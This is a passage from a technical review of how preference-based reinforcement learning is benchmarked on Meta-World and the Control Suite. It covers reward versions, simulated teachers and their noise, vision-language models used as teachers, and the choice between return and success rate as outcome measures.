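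Drawer Open gives a higher reward to an arm that does nothing useful. Its reward is the sum of two parts, up to 5 points for having the gripper at the handle and up to 5 for the position of the drawer. An agent that grips the handle and stays there gets more than half of the maximum with the drawer shut. The reward in Sweep Into, by contrast, stays low until the puck is almost at its target and then jumps to 10.

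Taranovic and colleagues' training data are consistent with this. They trained an agent on each task and saved its policy at four stages. On Drawer Open, the earliest saved policy succeeded in only 8% of attempts but earned 72% of the best policy's return. On Sweep Into, a policy that succeeded in 52% of attempts earned only 25% of the best policy's return.

The V2 rewards still contain opinions about method, and an oracle teacher passes them on. In Sweep Into, write $E$ for how well the gripper encloses and grips the puck and $P$ for how close the puck is to its target, both between 0 and 1. Until the puck arrives, the published reward is

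$$r = 2E + 2\,T(E, P)$$

Suppose the gripper holds the puck firmly at its starting point throughout one segment. $E$ is 1 and $P$ is a little above 0.1, so each step earns a little over 2 points. In another segment, the arm has nudged the puck to 6 cm from the target with the outside of the gripper. $P$ is now almost 1, but if $E$ is only 0.1, each step earns about 0.4. The oracle therefore prefers the first segment, although a person told to sweep the puck into the hole would probably choose the second.

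Many of the formulas also slightly violate the requirement that rewards should not depend on earlier steps. Their margins are starting distances, but the observation does not include the starting positions of the gripper and the object. If those positions vary between episodes, the same observation can have slightly different rewards. This effect is minor compared with V1's remembered grasp, but it can leave the reward model with some error even when the labels are perfect.

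More importantly, when PPO struggled on a task, the developers could add conditions to the task's reward formula until PPO learned it. An oracle teacher on Meta-World therefore answers from a reward tuned to be easy to learn from. Nobody has tuned a human teacher's preferences this way, so a method may need more answers from a person than from the oracle, even if the person never makes a mistake.

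### How the change of rewards distorted comparisons

At some point the V2 rewards replaced the V1 rewards in the software. McLean and colleagues call the change undocumented and trace its effect on multi-task learning research, where newer papers copied results from older papers that had used the other set of rewards.

They reimplemented five multi-task methods and trained each with both sets of rewards, using the settings from the original papers. They ran every method with ten random seeds and reported the interquartile mean (IQM) with a 95% confidence interval. Each test covered 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position. The table gives the percentage success rates of the three methods whose results they say researchers commonly compare incorrectly. Soft Modularization (SM) learns how to route information through shared modules, PaCo combines shared parameters with task-specific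 ones, and MOORE mixes the outputs of several expert networks. The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Tasks and source of the figure | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
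| MT50, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

PaCo's success rate on MT10 nearly triples, from 26.2% to 73.6%, when only the rewards change. In the published figures, MOORE leads SM by 17 points on MT10, but this lead comes from the rewards, since SM was trained on V1 and MOORE on V2. When both trained on V2, SM scored 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%, and when both trained on V1, SM was ahead by 10 points.

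Two of these figures are less certain, because a second table in the same paper gives PaCo's published result on MT10 as 71.6% instead of 85.4%, and MOORE's reproduced result on MT50 with V2 as 72.0% instead of 65.3%. With the higher figure, MOORE would be ahead of SM on MT50. Neither discrepancy affects the finding for MT10. McLean and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published results of a fourth method, PCGrad. They got 70.5% on MT10, compared with 90% in the original paper, and suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

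All five methods did better with V2. McLean and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards. SAC, on which the methods build, trains a network to predict future reward, which is hard when one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step and another gives far less. They measured a much lower prediction error with V2. Meta-learning was less sensitive to the choice of rewards. One of the two methods they tested did equally well with either set, but the other, which takes the raw reward as an input, did much worse with V1.

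None of these experiments involved learning from preferences, so their numbers don't apply directly to methods that do. Differences in reward scale between tasks don't matter when a preference-based agent is trained on one task at a time. Scale doesn't affect an oracle teacher's comparisons either, because multiplying every reward by 100 leaves each comparison unchanged. But it does affect the usual baseline, an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. A badly scaled reward could therefore lower the baseline's performance without harming the preference-trained agent, which would make the feedback method look better than it is.

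The two sets also reward different behaviour, which does affect the oracle. If the V1 reward for a task with no wall kept the step of lifting the object high enough to clear one, a V1 oracle would favour a segment in which the arm lifts the object high. V2 was designed to remove such motions, so a V2 oracle might well prefer a segment with a direct path. Two experiments with the same task name and budget, and a perfect teacher, could then train their reward models on different answers.

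Neither a paper's date nor the task names in its code reliably show which set of rewards it used. The revision of Yu and colleagues' paper that uses the V2 rewards appeared in 2021, the same year as PEBBLE and B-Pref. Task names in the release that accompanies *Meta-World+* end in "v3", as in reach-v3, but there is no third set of rewards, and users can explicitly select V1 or V2.

McLean and colleagues recommend that papers report their software version and that maintainers document any change that could affect results. They also want researchers to run the methods they compare against themselves instead of copying numbers from earlier papers. On their hardware, one run took about six hours on MT10 and about 25 on MT50, but rerunning methods is usually feasible for preference-learning experiments that train single tasks in simulation with a program as the teacher.

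### Episode lengths, goals and observations

Using the same reward version is not enough to make two experiments comparable, because researchers also change the tasks, for example by changing the episode length. Yu and colleagues trained with episodes of up to 500 steps. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance*, report that earlier multi-task work had used 150 steps, which they extended to 200.

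They had a good reason, because 150 steps are too few to complete some tasks reliably. Meta-World comes with a hand-written program for solving each task, and He and colleagues ran each program for 100 episodes. With 150 steps, 42 of the 50 programs succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the one for Disassemble succeeded only 50% of the time. With 200 steps, all 50 passed 90%, and Disassemble rose to 91%. An agent that exactly copied the Disassemble program would have failed about half the time under the shorter limit, only because it ran out of time. Episode length also directly affects returns. At 10 points per step, an agent can earn at most 1,500 in 150 steps, 2,000 in 200 and 5,000 in 500.

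Researchers also differ on whether objects and goals stay in one place. The original tasks have fixed goals, according to He and colleagues, who changed them so that objects and goals move at the start of every episode. Yu and colleagues' own account of MT10 is unclear. They count 50 variants of each of the ten tasks, which suggests 50 sets of positions, but also write that the positions "are fixed in all tasks". The difference matters because an agent that always finds the button in the same spot can succeed by memorising one movement. A reward model can likewise learn that a certain point in space is good without learning anything about buttons.

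If the goal moves between episodes, the agent and the reward model both need its position as input. *Contrastive Preference Learning* reports that Meta-World hides the goal by default, because of its origins in meta-learning, and that some earlier work had moved the goal between episodes without showing it. Suppose a puck slides left in the same way in two episodes, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An oracle teacher rates the motion highly in the first episode and poorly in the second. The reward model receives identical inputs with contradictory labels, and the best it can do is predict a rating between the two.

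Hiding the goal matters less on some tasks than on others. In Button Press, Door Open and Drawer Open, the program moves the button, door or drawer and the goal moves with it, so an agent that observes the object can work out the goal. In Sweep Into, only the puck moves, and the goal stays in the same place. In Peg Insert Side and in pushing a puck to a goal, the object and the goal move separately, so hiding the goal removes information that the agent can't get from the rest of the observation. The tasks that preference papers use most often are therefore among those least affected by hiding the goal.

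*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) also shows the goal and starts the arm from a random position, which the standard tasks don't do. Its labels depend on regret, which is how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available, and the paper describes the modified tasks as necessary for good regret labels. Taranovic and colleagues adopted both changes for PAWS and also left out the readings from the previous step, which an agent could otherwise use to estimate speed. Their comparison of PAWS with CPL is fair in this respect because they ran both on the same modified tasks. Comparing their 74% on Sweep Into with a result from the PEBBLE line of work would be unfair because the tasks differ, and also because one method is offline and the other interactive.

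Results for the same method can differ substantially even when researchers use the same rewards. He and colleagues trained SM on MT10 with the second version of the benchmark, 200-step episodes and random goals, and averaged 74.5% success over five runs. McLean and colleagues got 84.9% for the same method with V2 rewards, as the IQM of ten runs. The 10-point gap is as large as many of the improvements that papers report for a new method. Episode length, training time, code and the choice of average may all have contributed, but readers can't separate their effects from the published figures.

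## Simulating the teacher

After choosing a task, reward version and episode length, an experimenter must decide how the teacher will answer. The simplest choice is the oracle teacher, which takes a few lines of code and answers instantly. It also makes no mistakes, so a failed run suggests a problem with the learning method or the feedback budget rather than bad answers.

### What the oracle made possible

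Much of the evidence that preference learning works on these suites comes from oracle answers. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues trained agents on Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 queries, and ran each setting ten times. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE reached the same return as SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on top of PPO and gave it up to 2,100 queries, but it fell short of PPO trained on the ground-truth reward. Comparing each method with its own underlying algorithm was sensible because SAC makes better use of experience than PPO, so PEBBLE might have beaten the older method even if it had used the feedback no better.

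PEBBLE also matched SAC's success rate on all six Meta-World tasks, but with far larger query budgets. It was allowed 2,500 to 10,000 queries on Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and 25,000 or 50,000 on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. The result on those last two tasks suggests that comparisons contain enough information to recover the reward, though few people could answer that many queries.

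### B-Pref's six teachers

An oracle is also unrealistically reliable. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues therefore wrote one program that can imitate several human weaknesses, depending on its settings. Let $r_t$ be the ground-truth reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps, and $R(A)$ the sum of these rewards over segment A. For each query, the program goes through four steps:

1. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are both below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher declines to answer, because neither segment shows the desired behaviour.

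2. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher calls a tie.

3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses at random, and prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(A) - R_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reverses that choice.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward in place of the learned one and two extra parameters, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The constant $\beta$ controls how random the teacher's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of picking the segment with the higher sum approaches 1. When the discount $\gamma$ is 1, every step in a segment counts equally, and lower values give earlier steps less weight.

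The program recalculates the thresholds for skipping and ties during training, because fixed values would not suit every task. It sets each threshold to a tenth of the total reward the current policy earns in an average segment. For a walker with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns a reward of 30, so each threshold is 3.

Suppose this teacher compares two 50-step segments of that walker. In A, the walker earns 0.8 per step for 40 steps and then stumbles, earning 0.2 for the last 10, which gives a sum of 34. In B it earns 0.6 per step for 40 steps and 0.8 for the last 10, a sum of 32. The six standard teachers respond as follows:

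| Teacher | Setting that differs from the oracle | Response to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0) | A |
| Stoc (random) | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 88%, B with 12% |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 90%, B with 10% |
| Myopic (short memory) | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, by 7.3 to 4.1 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} = 3$ | A, since both sums exceed 3 |
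| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} = 3$ | tie, since the gap is only 2 |

The Skip teacher rarely declines on this task. A walker that stands still earns about 8 points in 50 steps, well above the threshold, so the teacher would decline only if both segments showed something like a walker lying on the ground.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 of the 50 steps. Fifty steps of Walker last 1.25 seconds, so the teacher's judgement depends mostly on the final quarter of a second. People may remember the end of a long clip best, but they seem unlikely to forget the first second of such a short one.

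B-Pref's oracle prefers the first segment if it has the higher sum of rewards and the second otherwise, so it never reports a tie, even when the sums are equal. On a sparse-reward task, it would therefore give the reward model many arbitrary preferences early in training.

Lee and colleagues changed only one setting at a time to isolate its effect. They acknowledge that one weakness alone may not match how people behave, and note that users can combine several. They did not derive the 10% error rate or the discount of 0.9 from measurements of people, so these values are best read as stress tests.

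### The same randomness setting in two suites

A less obvious problem with the Stoc teacher is that the formula in step 3 uses the absolute gap between two reward sums, but the two suites have different reward scales. A 50-step segment in the Control Suite can earn at most 50 points. Under Meta-World's V2 rewards, a 25-step segment, the length B-Pref uses there, can earn up to 250.

The table gives the probability that a Stoc teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse of two segments when the gap between them is the same share of the maximum in both suites.

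| Gap as a share of the maximum | Control Suite: gap in points | Control Suite: wrong answers | Meta-World: gap in points | Meta-World: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 38% | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| 2% | 1 | 27% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 4% | 2 | 12% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 25 | practically none |

With a gap of 4%, the teacher is wrong about once in 8 answers on Walker but once in 22,000 on Button Press. To get the same noise in both suites, an experimenter would have to lower $\beta$ on Meta-World to 0.2. Even then, the overall error rate would depend on which pairs the teacher compares. Early in training, the Stoc teacher answers almost at random on Walker because two segments of a fallen walker differ by a fraction of a point.

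B-Pref recalculates the thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers because the reward scales differ, as its supplement explains. For the Stoc teacher, however, B-Pref lists $\beta = 1$ on every task and mentions no rescaling of the rewards. If the rewards enter the formula unscaled, a method that copes with the Stoc teacher on Button Press has passed a much easier test than one that copes with it on Walker. The version of Meta-World is also uncertain, because the instructions published with B-Pref's code install it from the development branch, which changes over time, instead of from a fixed release. Anyone who reruns the Stoc teacher should print the rewards that reach it before relying on $\beta = 1$.

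### What the six teachers did to learning

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method with all six teachers on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases, with the largest leads on the two manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, but they often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, and an error rate of 10% was enough to seriously hurt performance.

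Christiano and colleagues tried to protect the reward model against such errors by assuming that some answers are random. Lee and colleagues tested a similar safeguard on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries. They trained the reward model with a target of 95% preference for the chosen segment instead of 100%, but found only a marginal gain.

More surprisingly, both the Equal and the Skip teacher were more useful than the oracle on Quadruped. A plausible explanation for why ties help is that the oracle's answers don't show how large a difference is. If one segment earns 34 points and the other 33.9, the oracle gives the same answer as it would if the second had earned 5, and training pushes the two predicted sums apart. A tie pulls them together, which is closer to the truth. The oracle is therefore not an upper limit on what a teacher can achieve, and a person who can answer "about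 the same" could in principle teach better than a program that always gets the order right.

B-Pref deliberately leaves out several difficulties. All four tasks have dense rewards, and agents receive exact measurements instead of images, because sparse rewards would add exploration problems and images would add perception problems. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether a learned reward still works when the physics or starting position changes.

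### Errors that follow a pattern

Unlike a person, the Mistake teacher is as likely to err when one walker is striding and the other is lying on the ground as when the two clips are almost identical. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human errors depend on what the clips show, and that methods that tolerate randomly flipped answers may not tolerate errors with a pattern. This criticism applies less to the Stoc teacher, which errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, but research on robustness to wrong answers has mostly used random flips.

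Li and colleagues corrupted an oracle's answers in several ways, three of which show the range:

- Distance noise makes an error more likely the more alike the two segments are, step by step.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the segments differ in the force of the motors or, on Meta-World, in the movement of the gripper.
- Margin noise falls on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts nearly equal sums.

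They tested these on *RIME* (2024), a method built to resist wrong answers. RIME compares each answer with the reward model's own prediction, keeps the answers that fit, and reverses those that strongly disagree with it. This works when the model is confident. For example, if the model gives A a 95% chance of being chosen and the teacher chooses B, the answer stands out. But margin noise puts all its errors where the model is unsure. When the model gives A a 52% chance, either answer looks plausible, so RIME misses the error.

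The table shows RIME's average final return over five runs with 30% noise.

| Task | Random flips | Distance | Magnitude | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 |
| Cheetah-run | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 |
| Quadruped-walk | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 197 | 3,897 | 1,618 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 851 | 1,477 | 860 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 1,306 | 3,477 | 865 |

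Margin noise did more harm than random flips on five of the six tasks, and on Hammer and Button Press it reduced the return by about two thirds. On Walker, however, all three patterns did less harm than random flips. An evaluator who tested only on Walker would have concluded that random flips do the most harm.

The general trend is less certain than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. They count how often a patterned error led to a lower return than random flips. On the Control Suite, this happened in 20 of 24 comparisons at 10% noise and 11 of 24 at 20% noise. But the 24 comparisons at 10% noise share only three baselines, one per task. If the five runs with random flips on Quadruped scored high by chance, patterned errors would look worse in all eight comparisons on that task, and those runs varied widely (575 points on average, with a standard deviation of 270). For one of the combined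 error types, they also tried several mixtures and kept the most harmful, which exaggerates the harm.

Some of the differences are also between agents that all failed. A quadruped earns 500 points for standing upright without moving, and every Quadruped result in the table is well below that.

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that a method without protection outperformed RIME in most settings, but their figures don't support this for PEBBLE. Across the seven patterned error types they tried on both methods, at four noise levels each, RIME had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 24 of 28 cases on Quadruped and 20 on Walker, but only 10 on Cheetah. Filtering out suspicious answers seems to help more often than not, though an evaluator might reasonably leave it out on Cheetah.

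On Walker, they also tried giving less weight to the comparisons most likely to be wrong. This consistently beat RIME when they knew both the type of error and its rate, but an experimenter working with real teachers would know neither.

### Simulating more than a choice between two clips

People can do more than pick the better clip, and programs can imitate some of that too. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, including Sweep Into:

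| Kind of feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of segment returns into ten equal bands and gives a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return and leaves out pairs that are too close |
| Demonstration | Runs an expert policy, trained on the true reward |
| Correction | Runs the expert from the start of a given segment and keeps the result if it is better |
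| Description | Groups similar states and actions, and gives each group its average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | Prefers the group with the higher average reward |

For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying reward instead of flipping answers, so errors occur mainly when the two segments have similar rewards. They recommend studies with people to find realistic noise levels.

With perfect feedback, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents. This is weak evidence that people should describe instead of compare, because each simulated description labels a small group of states and actions with a number from the ground-truth reward, and the reward model receives up to 10,000 of them. Together, these descriptions come close to giving the model the reward function itself, which no person could do. The ranking of the six kinds of feedback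 depends heavily on how much of the hidden reward each program reveals.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated teacher that also gives a reason for its choice. Meta-World's rewards contain separate parts for things like grasping, lifting and avoiding a wall. For each comparison, the program calculates how much each part contributed to the preferred segment's lead and picks one at random, favouring the larger contributions. If three parts contributed 2, 1 and 0 points, it would pick them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. It then describes the chosen part in a sentence, such as "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal".

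Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three tasks, with 2,000 comparisons and reasons for each, and tested them on a fourth, Pick-Place, without new feedback. With their proposed way of using the reasons, models correctly ordered 63% or 66% of the pairs on the new task, compared with 55% for a model without reasons and 50% for guessing. Each simulated reason names a part of the formula that the model is meant to recover, an advantage that a person's reasons would lack. A person might object that the arm moves jerkily, for example, which no part of the formula measures. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

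### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model can answer queries from an image and a written description of the task. Unlike a scripted teacher, it has no access to the ground-truth reward, which makes the test much less circular than usual. It also makes mistakes without being programmed to, so researchers don't have to guess a noise pattern in advance.

Li and colleagues measured such mistakes with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open-weight model. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the smallest version answered wrongly 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An agent trained on its answers still learned the task, with a return of −201, while an agent trained on answers flipped at random at the same rate failed, with a return of −2,237. Most of the errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. The middle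 version was wrong only 7% of the time, yet its agent scored −158, well below the −22 reached with random flips at that rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so the reversal may be due to chance.

On Meta-World's Soccer task, where the arm must push a ball into a goal, the error rates were 46%, 36% and 30%, and no agent solved it. In one image the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view.

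Newer models do better, at least on tasks that suit them. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher on three Meta-World tasks. The model either compared two images or ranked three to five at once. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Teacher's answers | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
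|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two images | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Choice between two images, after a written analysis | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Ranking of four images | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Oracle baseline | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The ranking row is for a reward model trained on whole rankings. When variants that split the rankings into pairs or use other group sizes are included, the best result was 54% on Door Close and 45% on Button Press. The model simulating the teacher therefore matched the oracle baseline as a teacher on one task and was about half as good on the other two. A run took 728 calls to this model for plain comparisons and 1,456 when each comparison included an analysis. Ranking four images also takes one call per query, but yields six pairwise comparisons instead of one. Ranking gave no clear advantage in success rate, but with five seeds and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment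 could have detected only a very large one.

Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks whose progress is easy to see in a picture. They moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot arm transparent so it would not block the view. They report that the models they tried were sensitive to camera position and performed poorly on grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy even on a task that only requires the arm to reach a point. Their results are therefore closer to a best case than to an average over Meta-World's 50 tasks.

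Both groups also showed the model single images instead of clips. One image does not show speed, so their method would need several frames per segment to replace the oracle on the Control Suite's locomotion tasks.

### What to report about the feedback

Two experiments can use the same algorithm and the same oracle and still give the agent very different amounts of help. PEBBLE and B-Pref, which share three authors and appeared in the same year, illustrate this:

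| Setting | PEBBLE, Control Suite | B-Pref, Control Suite | PEBBLE, Meta-World | B-Pref, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per segment | 50 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Feedback budget | 400–1,400 | 500–2,000 | 2,500–50,000 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Queries per session | 20–140 | 50–200 | 64 or 128 | 50 or 100 |
| Steps between sessions | 20,000 | 20,000 or 30,000 | 2,400 or 4,800 | 5,000 |

The number of queries means little without the segment length. On Sweep Into, the largest budget was 50,000 queries in PEBBLE and 20,000 in B-Pref, but the teacher judges a million steps of behaviour in both cases, because a PEBBLE query shows two segments of 10 steps and a B-Pref query shows two of 25. Longer segments can also make each query more informative. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps. An oracle compares long and short segments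 equally fast, but a person needs more time to watch a longer clip, so counting only queries leaves out part of the human effort.

The schedule determines which behaviour the teacher sees. In B-Pref's Control Suite experiments, every budget is spread over ten sessions, so feedback on Walker ends after roughly 200,000 steps whether the agent gets 500 answers or 2,000. On Meta-World, feedback takes 200 sessions over about a million steps. Lee and colleagues also compared a constant number of queries per session with schedules that start at double that number and shrink, or start at half and grow. With the total held fixed, these small variations made little difference on most tasks, but the comparison did not cover extremes such as asking every question at the start, which had failed in the 2017 experiments.

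How the program picks pairs can matter more. The B-Pref experiments confirmed that choosing uncertain pairs helps on Quadruped, while choosing pairs that differed as much as possible from one another was slower than random choice and no better. The Equal teacher called more ties when the pairs were uncertain, but the agents still earned higher returns. In PEBBLE's Meta-World experiments, the selection methods differed little on Drawer Close and Window Open, but uncertain pairs generally gave better results on the other four tasks. PEBBLE's main experiments select pairs by the uncertainty of the prediction, B-Pref's select them by disagreement between several reward models, and those of Katkuri and colleagues select them at random. If a new method also changes the selection rule, that rule may explain its lead. The experimenter can check this by running the older method with the new rule.

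If the teacher can skip queries, the report should state whether skipped ones count towards the budget, since a person still spends time watching them. If the teacher makes errors, the report should give both its settings and the share of its answers that disagreed with the oracle's, separately for each task and for early and late training. Measuring this takes no extra effort with a scripted teacher, and it would show whether $\beta = 1$ meant one wrong answer in eight or one in thousands.

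## Choosing the outcome measure: episode return or success rate

PEBBLE and B-Pref evaluate trained agents by episode return on the Control Suite and by success rate on Meta-World, but some papers report returns on both suites. The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Why researchers grade with the hidden reward

A preference-trained agent never receives the ground-truth reward, so it cannot have maximised the return directly. The return is also easy to measure exactly, because the simulator already computes the reward at every step. The same behaviour always gets the same score, and nobody has to watch a video.

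The reward model's output would be a poor substitute for episode return or success rate because the policy has been trained to maximise it. If the policy learns behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, the output goes up while the behaviour gets worse. The output's scale is also arbitrary, since B-Pref's reward model passes its output through a bounded function, whatever the range of the true reward.

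Plotting the learned reward against the true one is still a useful check. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues did this for trained policies on Sweep Into and Walker and found the two "reasonably well-aligned". But the plot covers only situations the trained policy reaches, so it could miss that a reward model is right about good walking but badly wrong about falls the policy now avoids.

The return also allows a comparison with an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

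### Normalized return

B-Pref turns this comparison into a ratio:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward}}$$

Suppose SAC averages 940 points on walker-walk when it trains on the true reward. A preference-trained agent with 500 queries averages 705, so its normalized return is 705/940, or 0.75. With 1,000 queries it averages 893, which gives 0.95. Lee and colleagues repeat this calculation for several query budgets to measure how efficiently a method uses feedback.

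In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues call the agent trained on the true reward an upper bound. But some preference-trained agents in the 2017 experiments did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, so the ratio of a preference-trained agent's score to a true-reward agent's score can exceed 1.

The ratio also depends on which baseline is in the denominator. Suppose a method built on SAC averages 846 points and SAC itself 940, while a method built on PPO averages 570 and PPO itself 600. When each method's return is divided by that of its own baseline, the PPO method scores higher (0.95 against 0.90), although its robot walks much worse. The PPO method has lost less by learning from preferences, but someone who wants a walking robot would choose the SAC method. A paper should therefore report the raw returns as well.

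The baseline also needs to go through the same reward-free exploration phase as the preference-based methods, as SAC and PPO do in B-Pref. Otherwise, a benefit of exploration could be mistaken for a benefit of feedback.

Another weakness is that a normalized return of 0 does not correspond to doing nothing useful. A quadruped that stands still earns 500 points. If the baseline earns 900, the motionless robot has a normalized return of 0.56, and one that earns 700 gets 0.78. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the score for standing still, $R_0$, from both returns:

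$$\frac{R_{\text{preference}} - R_0}{R_{\text{baseline}} - R_0}$$

The robot with 700 points then gets 200/400, or 0.5. The correction is smaller on walker-walk, where standing still earns only 167 points, and lowers the 0.75 from the earlier example to 0.70. Averaging uncorrected ratios over the two tasks would overstate the performance of any method that keeps a quadruped upright.

### Why Meta-World uses success instead

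Yu and colleagues chose success rate for Meta-World because reward values are "not directly indicative" of how successful a policy is. An arm can build up a high return by staying near the goal without reaching it.

In a hypothetical task with 500-step episodes, an arm earns 1 point per step while it moves toward the object, 5 per step while it hovers beside the goal, and 10 per step once the task is complete.

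| | Hovering arm | Late arm | Early arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the way, at 1 point | 50 | 400 | 60 |
| Steps hovering, at 5 points | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps with the task complete, at 10 points | 0 | 100 | 440 |
| Return | 2,300 | 1,400 | 4,460 |
| Task completed | no | yes | yes |

The hovering arm never completes the task but earns 900 more points than the late arm. The late arm would have to finish before step 300 to earn more than the hovering arm. Such gaps between return and success also occur in practice, as with the Drawer Open policy that earned 72% of the best policy's return but succeeded in 8% of attempts.

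Returns are also hard to compare between the V1 and V2 rewards because their scales differ so much. Success rates at least always run from 0 to 100%.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* page in the Meta-World documentation, researchers should evaluate agents by their success rate, not by the reward they collect. The software's evaluation functions also output average returns, but these need careful interpretation. The functions assume a setting that ends each episode at the first success, so a fast agent has less time to collect points. Under that rule, the early arm in the table would earn about 70 points, the late arm about 410 and the hovering arm still 2,300, which reverses the desired order.

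B-Pref follows the Meta-World convention and reports its manipulation results as success rates, but it states this only in a footnote. The paper introduces normalized return as its measure and labels its main results that way. The footnote is also unclear about whether the success rates are divided by the baseline's success rate.

### What a success rate leaves out

Success rate treats an arm that finishes the task in 60 steps the same as one that takes 400, while return reflects the difference. Neither measure shows how hard the arm hit the object or whether it jerked on the way, unless the task's reward includes a term for it.

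A success rate also treats a near miss like a complete failure. Suppose one method stops every drawer half a centimetre short of the accepted range, while another opens the drawer fully in half of its attempts and never touches the handle in the rest. Their success rates are 0% and 50%, but the first method may need only slightly more feedback. When feedback is limited, every method may score 0%, and the experimenter can't tell which came closest. The simulator already has numbers that would help, such as the final distance to the goal and the number of steps until success.

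The meaning of a success rate also depends on the test positions. In the documented procedure for single-task and multi-task training, the agent gets one test episode for each of the 50 goal positions it trained on. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the agent could open a drawer in a new place. Only the meta-learning tests use new positions.

### Success at any step or at the last step

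Whether an episode counts as a success can depend on when the program checks. The Farama Foundation's rule counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any step. If a puck slides through the target zone at step 200 and stops 20 cm beyond it, the episode succeeds under this rule. It would fail under a stricter rule that checks only the last step.

The any-step rule makes sense for pressing a button, since people don't mind if the button is then released. For a task like placing an object on a shelf, checking the last step is closer to what people mean by success. The two rules' results should rarely differ for a door or drawer that stays where the arm leaves it, but they can often differ when the gripper has to reach a point in space or when the object slides freely.

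Under the any-step rule, a longer episode can only raise the success rate, because the agent gets more chances to pass through the target zone, including by accident. The last-step rule can count a completed task as a failure, for example when an arm finishes at step 100 but knocks the object away at step 490. One compromise is to require the success condition to hold for several steps in a row.

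B-Pref's description leaves unclear whether its results use the any-step or the last-step rule. The footnote refers to success "as defined by the Meta-world authors", but Yu and colleagues define success by a distance and don't specify the step at which to check it. The instructions published with B-Pref's code explain the settings for the simulated teachers but not the rule for success. Anyone who reruns the benchmark can find the rule in the evaluation loop, which either keeps the highest value of the success flag during an episode (any-step) or reads the flag only after the final step (last-step).

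Naming the measure after the rule is a simple way to avoid the confusion. For example, the *Logs and Results* page of RLinf, a robot-learning toolkit, lists a measure called "success_once", the share of episodes with at least one success.

### Why the best result of each run is too high

Experimenters usually test an agent many times during training and may be tempted to report the best of these tests. Yu and colleagues do this in their main results table, where the figures, including 68% on MT10 and 39% on MT50, are averages of maximum success rates over ten runs.

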